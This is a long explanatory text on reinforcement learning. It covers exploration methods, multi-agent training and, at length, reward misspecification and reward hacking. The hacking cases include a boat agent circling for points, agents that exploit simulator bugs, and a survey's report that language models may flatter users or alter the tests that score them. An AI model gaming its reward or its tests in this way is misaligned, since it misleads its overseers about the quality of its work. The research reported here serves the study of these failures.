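In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple full of ladders, ropes, skulls and locked doors. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards, and DQN scored zero. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random does earn a reward by finding the first key, but only once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the first room once every few million. Such rare successes give an agent very little to learn from, and the first level alone has 24 rooms.

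One response is an exploration bonus that rewards novelty. If the agent can count its visits to a state, the bonus might be 1/√n on the nth visit, which is 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. Counting fails on raw screens because they rarely repeat exactly. Prediction error is another measure of novelty. A network predicts the next screen, and the agent gets a larger bonus when the prediction is further off. The bonus shrinks as places become familiar and easier to predict.

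Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose one room contains a fair coin that the agent can flip, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 forever, while the error in every other room falls toward zero. The agent therefore ends up flipping the coin over and over. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent finds a television showing static and never leaves.

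Burda and colleagues, at the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, avoided this problem with a method called random network distillation (RND). They froze a neural network with random weights and trained a second network to predict the first one's output for the current screen. The agent's bonus is the second network's error. In the coin example, there are two screens, heads and tails, and the frozen network always gives the same output for each. Once the second network has learned to predict both outputs, the bonus disappears, however unpredictable the flips are. RND handles endless variety less well than unpredictable events. An agent watching a television that kept showing new pictures could go on earning a bonus until the second network had learned to generalise to them.

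Randomness in the game's controls also caused the noisy-TV problem. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of button presses, the researchers used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting what would happen next kept moving back and forth between two rooms. It could not predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway, so the prediction error never went away. That agent averaged 400 points, while an agent using RND averaged 8,152. The same basic learner, PPO, averaged 2,497 without a bonus, and the human average was 4,753. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

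Agents trained only on the RND bonus, without the game score, still found more than half the rooms, and one run reached 21 rooms. They also earned points because they used keys to open doors to new rooms.

When combining the two rewards, Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue past the end of a game, because an undiscovered room is still novel after the agent dies. They cut off the score return at death, since otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose, and restart to collect it again. Once an agent had earned all the points it could reliably get, the novelty bonus often led it to jump back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because it had seldom survived such moments and they still counted as novel.

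RND rarely got past the first level. The level has six locked doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the last room is behind two of those doors. To reach it, the player must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Neither the score nor the novelty bonus gives an agent enough reason to save its keys.

#### Go-Explore

In Go-Explore, by contrast, the agent remembers where it has been. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) attribute the trouble with bonuses to two failures. In detachment, the agent uses up the bonus near a promising area, leaves, and later has no bonus to lead it back. In derailment, the agent tries to return to a distant place, but its random exploratory actions knock it off course.

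*Go-Explore* (2019) keeps an archive of "cells", which the paper describes as interestingly different game states, along with the route that led to each. It picks a cell, returns there without exploring, then explores from there with random actions and adds any new cells to the archive. A better route to a known cell replaces the old one.

This helps in the corridor with a better exit ten steps to the left, where an agent that seldom steps left has almost no chance of going straight to that exit. If the agent instead returns each time to the leftmost square it has reached and then steps left or right at random, it needs two tries on average to gain each square, or about 20 to reach the exit. The real algorithm spreads its choices over many cells and takes longer, but it also doesn't have to rely on chance to get back to where it has already been.

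In the main experiments, "returning" meant reloading a saved state of the simulator. The routes found this way worked only if nothing unexpected happened, so a second phase used the best ones as demonstrations to train an ordinary policy under sticky actions. The resulting agents averaged 43,791 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with the previous best of 11,618 under the same rules.

That version defined cells by shrinking the screen image until similar screens looked the same. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined them by room, position, level and keys, the average score rose about 40-fold to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The method's success depends heavily on how people define a new place.

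| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, cells from room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

Reloading a saved state also requires a simulator. A travel assistant that buys the wrong ticket cannot restore the airline's website to its earlier state. But Ecoffet and colleagues showed that a trained policy can return the agent to earlier states instead, which makes the method usable in environments that cannot be saved and reloaded.

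### Several learners in one world

A Markov decision process has one agent. When several act at once, the usual model is a Markov game, which Littman brought into reinforcement learning in 1994. The next state now depends on everyone's actions, and each agent i has its own reward:

p(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ)  and  rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

From the point of view of agent 1, the other agents are part of the environment. The chance that its action a₁ leads to s′ is an average over what the others might do:

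p₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

written here for two agents, with the sum over the second agent's actions. If π₂ changes because the second agent is learning, so does p₁, even though the rules are the same. Researchers say that the environment is non-stationary.

For example, two delivery robots might meet at a narrow door, where going through succeeds unless both try at once. If the second robot tries 10% of the time, going is worth 0.9 to the first. Once the second robot has learned to try 80% of the time, going is worth 0.2. The first robot's original estimate, which was correct, is now much too high, and a replay memory full of steps from before the change will keep it wrong for longer.

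The same instability can be useful when the agents are opponents. In the policy-gradient rule, the size of an update depends on the difference between the return and what the agent expected. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster expects −1 and gets −1, so the difference is 0 and the policy doesn't change. Against an equal opponent, wins and losses both differ from the expected return, so the agent can learn from either. Self-play provides an equal opponent at every skill level, so it acts as a curriculum without anyone having to design one.

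Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. An agent that plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then scissors, then rock again, and beats its latest version each time without getting any better. Training against older versions as well makes this less likely.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which each hero makes some 20,000 decisions, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play the game for ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

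A Dota 2 match ends in a win or a loss, but OpenAI Five also trained on rewards for events during play. A win added 5 points, a hero's death subtracted 1, each unit of gold gained added 0.006, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks added 6. The developers chose these rewards from their knowledge of the game. To keep late events from dominating, they multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so a barracks destroyed at 45 minutes was worth about 0.6, compared with 5 for winning. They also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.

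Berner and colleagues modelled these hints loosely on potential-based shaping, but acknowledge that its guarantee does not apply. So they ran a small-scale test without the hints, rewarding agents only for winning or losing and lengthening the period over which rewards count from three minutes to an hour. These agents needed much more practice than those with the hints, but they learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. They reached 155 on the project's skill scale, compared with about 100 for the program; a gap of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. They seemed weak in the opening but good at coordinating fights near the end, when the reward was close. The full system rose above 250, but the researchers did not run the small-scale test long enough to find out whether agents could get that far without the hints.

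In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. Over four days it then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them, including games that humans abandoned. The contest covered 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and fixed scripts bought the items.

During those ten months, the game's publisher released new versions and the researchers changed the agent's inputs and actions, so the training world was not fixed either. The team transferred the old network into each new set-up more than twenty times, a procedure they called surgery. Afterwards they spent two months training a new agent from scratch in the final set-up, and it won over 98% of its games against the original. The original agent had levelled off below what a new one could reach with the same reward and game. Berner and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem, but the comparison is an early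 sign that an agent's training history can limit its performance independently of its reward and world.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game *StarCraft II*, trained in a league of agents instead of by plain self-play. The agents first learned to imitate human games. The main agents then trained to beat every agent in the league, while others, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in particular opponents. An exploiter that played poorly overall could still win with a reckless early attack, and the main agents would then have to learn to defend against it. Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019 that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

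Exploiters can also expose weaknesses in seemingly unbeatable agents. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman Go program in the style of AlphaZero. Later versions of their attack won more than 97% of games against it, although the attacker loses to amateurs. Self-play had prepared KataGo for strong opponents, but it remained vulnerable to unusual play.

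### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI in which two teams played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The seekers could not move at the start, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The hiders earned 1 per step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

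Six strategies appeared over hundreds of millions of games:

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run.
2. The hiders pushed boxes together to build shelters and locked them in place.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders took the ramps away or locked them before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter, because the simulator allowed an agent to move a box while standing on it.
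6. The hiders locked every box before they built their shelter.

Each new strategy made the other team's old one inadequate. The reward rule stayed the same throughout, so a fixed reward does not by itself prevent new behaviour. Baker and colleagues compared these agents with ones trained on novelty bonuses and found that competition led to skills that people would more readily recognise as useful. But the objects and physics were also fixed, so the contest can keep producing new strategies only as long as the boxes and ramps allow them. Box surfing shows that agents will use whatever the simulator permits, including what its designers did not intend.

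### When each agent maximises its own reward

Hide-and-seek and Dota are zero-sum between teams, but most real situations aren't. When agents could all gain from restraint, rewarding each one separately can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two agents share a fishing ground. If both hold back, each earns 3. If one overfishes while the other holds back, the first earns 4 and the second 0. If both overfish, each earns 1. Overfishing therefore earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does. Two agents that each learn perfectly to maximise their own return will both overfish, earning a total of 2 instead of 6.

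Leibo and colleagues studied such social dilemmas in 2017 with deep Q-networks. In their game *Gathering*, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that removed the other for a while. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger networks fired more. In a second game, *Wolfpack*, which gave higher rewards for hunting together, larger networks led to more cooperation, so the effect of greater ability depended on the rewards.

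Sharing rewards is one remedy. OpenAI Five had a setting called team spirit, τ, which mixed each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team average ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

In the fishing example, an agent would get 4 − 2τ by overfishing while the other holds back, and 3 by also holding back. Restraint becomes the better choice once τ exceeds 0.5, and the same threshold applies if the other agent overfishes. OpenAI adjusted τ for a different reason. Early in training, a hero learns faster from its own successes than from a noisy team average, so OpenAI started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 as the heroes improved. The reward was therefore not strictly fixed. OpenAI could apply this remedy because it controlled every agent's reward, but the owners of competing fishing fleets don't have that authority.

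### Levels the agent has never seen

The Atari agents were trained and tested on the same games, so a high score might come from skill or from habits that fit those particular screens. To separate the two, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used *CoinRun*, a platform game in which a program generates the levels and the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin at the far end. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had never played.

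Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and the gap was still visible at 16,000. Agents that trained on a new level in every episode did best on the test. A person would probably need only a few dozen levels to learn to run right and jump over obstacles.

*Procgen*, which the group released in 2019, repeated the test with 16 generated games. Agents typically needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they began to cope with new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on training levels. Once the training set was large enough, adding more levels could even improve scores on the training levels, perhaps because variety made the real skill easier to learn than the shortcuts.

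The reward in these tests was correct throughout, and more reward would not have helped, because the agents lacked variety in their training world. Procgen supplies variety only within each game, since a game's levels all come from one generator and share the same goal and physics. DeepMind's XLand (2021) later varied the goals as well.

### Why the successes do not carry over directly

AlphaZero is rewarded for the result of a chess game, which is also the goal, so optimizing the reward harder doesn't lead it away from the goal. The travel assistant is rewarded for a confirmed booking, which is only evidence of a good trip, so what the reward leaves out matters more as the agent optimizes harder. Even some video games have this problem. In 2016, an agent in a boat-race game scored more by going in circles than by finishing the race.

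Games also have complete rules. AlphaZero's search can look ahead because the rules determine exactly what follows each move, and Go-Explore can reload a position because the simulator stores its complete state. No simulator represents a hospital or a company's accounts this completely. MuZero and its successors learn a model from experience, but that model will not include a rare event that never occurred in training.

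Agents can also fail repeatedly in games because a failed attempt uses up only computing time. The RND agents typically trained on 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at Atari's 60 frames per second. Later methods need far less. In 2021, EfficientZero beat average human scores on a standard set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play per game. But an agent still dies many times in two hours of Atari, and one that handles real money or patients may not be able to risk a single comparable failure.

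## 2016–2023: scores that come apart from the goal

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. People who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores.

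The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) later attributed the failure to reward shaping in which the hints, here the points for targets, were not potential-based.

Researchers often describe such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam marks, for example, usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure to score well may start to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law implies that training on a proxy will at first improve the true reward and later reduce it. It does not specify how often this happens or how much training it takes.

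### More capable agents, lower true reward

To study the problem under controlled conditions, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote down both a true reward and a plausible proxy for each task. They used four simulated environments:

- road traffic that includes a few self-driving cars
- a city's restrictions during the COVID pandemic
- insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes
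- the Atari game *Riverraid*.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards and scored them on the true rewards. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by making the neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger. As capability increased, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies.

| Error in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
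|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to join a highway from a side road, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the side road and never let them join. Keeping a car waiting can raise the average speed even though its commuter never arrives. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it joins, all ten drive at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stays where it is, the other nine drive at 30 and the average over all ten is 27.

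In four of the five failures, the agent suddenly switched to a different kind of behaviour once the networks passed a certain size, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

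A proxy can fail even if it usually agrees with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found that the two were still positively correlated after training in most of the cases they checked, including cases where training had lowered the true reward.

Two of the five failures depend heavily on what counts as the true reward. In the pandemic task, the larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward was lower only because it included the political harm of restricting people before there were clear signs of infection. In the diabetes task, the larger agents reduced the medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. In both tasks, the larger agents did better than the smaller ones at what their proxies described, but the proxies left out something a voter or a patient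 might care about.

The result in *Riverraid* was more favourable. One proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints. A few agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without shooting.

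### A guarantee that almost no proxy meets

Tests like these can show that a proxy fails, but they can't show that it is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for conditions that would guarantee safety. Write J(π) for a policy's expected return under the true reward and J̃(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

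J̃(π′) > J̃(π)  and  J(π′) < J(π).

If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that increases the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it, there are eight possible policies, and this proxy is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never reduces the number of clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning both other rooms.

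The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. A policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else has a proxy return and a true return of 0.6. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.9.

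Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every finite environment. A policy's expected return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If we use these visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point in space, and all the policies with the same return lie on a flat surface. A second reward has flat surfaces of its own. If these tilt differently, then from any point with room to move in every direction, some small step increases one return and reduces the other. This cannot happen if the two rewards rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem says that these are the only exceptions. Potential-based shaping falls under them because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

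The result holds for any set of policies that has some volume in this space, including the set of all policies and the set of policies whose proxy return is close to the best, so a designer can't avoid it by ignoring bad policies. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, because the gaps between the points let one tilt the surfaces slightly without reversing the order of any pair.

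A proxy counts as hackable even if the two rewards disagree by a tiny amount, or only about policies that training would never reach, so the theorem does not predict that training will go wrong. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though nobody expects a dishwashing robot to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and add that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care.

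*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. It occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than some base policy, such as typical human driving. Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to clean each room, so it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. A robot that maximises the two-room proxy cleans at least two. The proxy is therefore safe by this definition, even though the theorem rules it out.

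### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used the same geometry to explain the rise and fall. In the space of visit counts, the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward's return grows fastest in one direction, and training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it meets a side.

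Suppose a policy moves across a flat map on which the proxy return grows fastest toward the northeast and the true return grows fastest toward the north-northwest, 67.5 degrees away. Each kilometre northeast adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.38 to the true return. When the policy reaches a wall that runs from west to east, it can no longer go north, but it can still increase the proxy return by 0.71 per kilometre by going east. Each kilometre east lowers the true return by 0.38. Neither the proxy nor the true goal has changed, but the wall blocks movement north, which increased both returns.

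To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each one, they drew two rewards at random and blended them to get ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This happened less often when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. Since the rewards were random, we can't infer from the 19.3% figure how often a reward written by an engineer would fail.

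The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. The designer chooses an angle θ, the largest that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward),

where the distance is in visit counts, and the size of the reward is the fastest rate at which its return can grow. On the map, that size is 1. With θ at 67.5 degrees, sin θ is 0.92. The northeast leg gains 1 per kilometre, so training continues, while the eastward leg gains only 0.71, so training stops at the wall. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.5 and training could go on. This is safe, because no reward within 30 degrees of northeast decreases toward the east.

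The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer's estimate of θ is too small. In large environments, the visit counts would have to be estimated from many trial runs, which can take a lot of computation and be imprecise.

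### Learning the reward from human judgements

OpenAI's report on the boat suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it from going in circles. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned this idea into a general method. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict the reward from people's choices, so no one has to write it.

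The method repeats three steps, which run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment and trains on the rewards that the current model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

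P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable. The formula is close to the one chess players use to turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Even with 5,500 comparisons per game, they learned well in only some of seven Atari games. In *Q\*bert*, they failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The method also worked where no reward existed, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

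People can recognise a good backflip without being able to define one, so the method removes the need to write a formula. The reward model is still a proxy, though. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some *Pong* agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips showed only unskilled play, so the model learned only part of the true reward. In the full method, the reward is not fixed, because the model is updated as people judge the agent's latest behaviour.

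### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers later applied the method to language models, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback. The agent's action is a written answer, and the reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far one can optimize answers for the reward model's score before they get worse.

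Measuring this with people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. The model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and they called its scores the gold reward. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those judgements. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and tracked the gold reward as they did so.

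They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed

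R(d) = d(α − βd)  for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d)  for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how quickly the reward improves at first, and β sets how strongly it later declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The other formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

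Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1, so that the true reward is d(1 − 0.1d).

| Distance d | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. At 10 it is back to zero, and all the optimisation has achieved nothing. Beyond that, the answers are worse than those of the untrained model. In the experiments, the proxy score kept climbing throughout. (These values of α and β only illustrate the shape, since reaching a distance of 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples.)

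In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Halving β in the example would move the peak to a distance of 10 and raise its height to 5. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a greater distance. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

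The curves are averages, and individual answers are much less regular. The language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado, with scores of 0.90 and −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored well on both.

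Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus noise that varies as much as the quality does. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then 1 point better than average in true quality, on average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

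Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements should therefore help. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds of retraining would add βd log k to the final gold reward. This prediction fits the *Pong* result, but they did not test it in the experiment.

The gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model did not over-optimise more. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks often did worse, but the settings differ. In the traffic task, a larger network could find a strategy that smaller ones had missed, while the larger language model started with better answers. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes.

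Their experiment leaves out errors in human judgements. They describe an earlier case in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted the human judgements perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Many flawed proxies work well enough, as OpenAI said in its report on the boat. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no fall in true reward as the networks grew. About four in five of Karwowski and colleagues' random proxies also caused no fall. Even a proxy that eventually fails can be useful at first, so a designer can reasonably train on it for a while and then stop. In the worked example, stopping at a distance of 2 gives 64% of the highest possible true reward.

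It is hard to know when to stop training, because the proxy score doesn't show when the true reward has peaked. Gao and colleagues could look at the gold reward, and Karwowski and colleagues knew the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Outside such experiments, someone has to keep checking the results against the real goal, for example by asking people to judge new samples. Sudden shifts in behavior make this harder, since the results of checking last month's agent may not apply to a more capable one. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A faulty insulin policy could harm patients, so it needs more checking than an agent that steers a boat in a video game.

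The theorems don't settle this, because they cover only environments with a finite number of states and don't predict which policies a neural network will find, or in what order.

### Evidence from newer language models

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the true reward can rise and then fall with these methods too. It estimated the true reward by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the new answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic curve in d, so there is better evidence for the general shape than for the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same pattern both with and without a separate reward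 model, and notes that no explicit law yet described how the amount of comparison data affects it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer models, describes similar failures. Models trained on human preferences may write needlessly long answers or agree with whatever the user says, because people tended to reward both. Automatic checks of mathematics or code avoid some of these biases but introduce others. A check of only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound proof, and language models that can use tools may alter the tests that score them.

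Wang and colleagues suggest a common cause, which they call the proxy compression hypothesis. A single score stands for many things that people want, so very different answers can receive the same reward, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. They offer this to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Pan and colleagues' results support that trend, but Gao and colleagues found no sign of it when they changed only the size of the language model.

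## 2018–2025: learning from recorded data alone

A hospital cannot let an untrained policy choose patients' insulin doses, but it may already have years of records of doses and their results. Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, trains a policy on such records alone, without letting it try any actions during training. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, give medical records, driving videos and internet-use logs as examples of data that people already collect.

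The simplest way to use a log is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what the recorded person did. A good clone does about as well as the people it copies and repeats their mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards in the records to try to do better than those people. Q-learning can in principle use old logs, but it often fails badly when trained on logs alone.

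### How one missing action spoils the estimates

Suppose a booking site has three pages, for flights, passenger details and payment. Each page has two buttons, Continue and Express. Continue leads to the next page, and on the payment page it completes the booking for a reward of 1. Express leads to a dead end with no reward. The human agents in the logs always clicked Continue. With γ = 0.9, the true values of Continue on the three pages are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as in the corridor.

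A Q-network gives Express a value too, and no record corrects it. Suppose this value happens to be 1.5 on the payment page and 0 on the other two. The target for Continue on the details page uses the highest estimate on the page that follows:

0 + 0.9 × max(1, 1.5) = 1.35.

It should be 0.9. The target on the flights page then becomes 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215 instead of 0.81. The wrong value for a button that nobody clicked has raised the estimates for a button with thousands of records. The finished policy clicks Continue twice and then Express, and earns nothing.

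This can happen even when the network's guesses are right on average. Suppose Express on the payment page were also really worth 1, and the network guessed 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The target uses the higher of the two estimates, which would be 1 half the time and 1.5 the other half, or 1.25 on average. Choosing the highest of several uncertain scores favours overestimates, as it does with an over-optimised reward model.

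In live training, the agent would soon correct this mistake. It would click Express, receive 0 and, with a learning rate of 0.5, lower its estimate from 1.5 to 0.75. That is below 1, so it would go back to Continue. An agent that has only the logs never gets this correction.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the problem extrapolation error. In one test, they trained two agents side by side to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Both used the same algorithm and the same stored steps, but only one chose the actions recorded in those steps. The other, the offline agent, did much worse in every run. When the data came from an expert, the offline agent soon learned to take actions that the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

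Scarce data causes similar errors. If one payment in ten fails but the log contains only three payments, all successful, the learner will treat failure as impossible.

### Staying with recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to take the maximum in the Q-learning update only over actions that appear in the data for the next state. On the payment page, the only such action is Continue, worth 1, so the target for the details page is 0.9 again.

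This rule can still improve on the people in the logs. Suppose some travellers went from the flights page to the details page and gave up, while others opened the details page from a saved link and completed the booking. Nobody went all the way from the flights page to a completed booking. The update gives the details page a high value because the second group booked from it, then passes that value back to the flights page through the first group's clicks. Fu and colleagues call this stitching, and it lets an agent pursue an outcome along a route that no single person in the records followed.

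Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in environments without randomness, the rule does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any recorded state, provided that the values are kept in a table and the data contains complete episodes. Robots need an approximation of the rule, because the exact force in a joint almost never repeats. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning, or BCQ, trains one network to propose n actions similar to those in the data. Another network adjusts each proposal slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n at 1 and no adjustment, BCQ is close to cloning the recorded behaviour. As n and the permitted adjustment grow, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, and the errors of Q-learning return.

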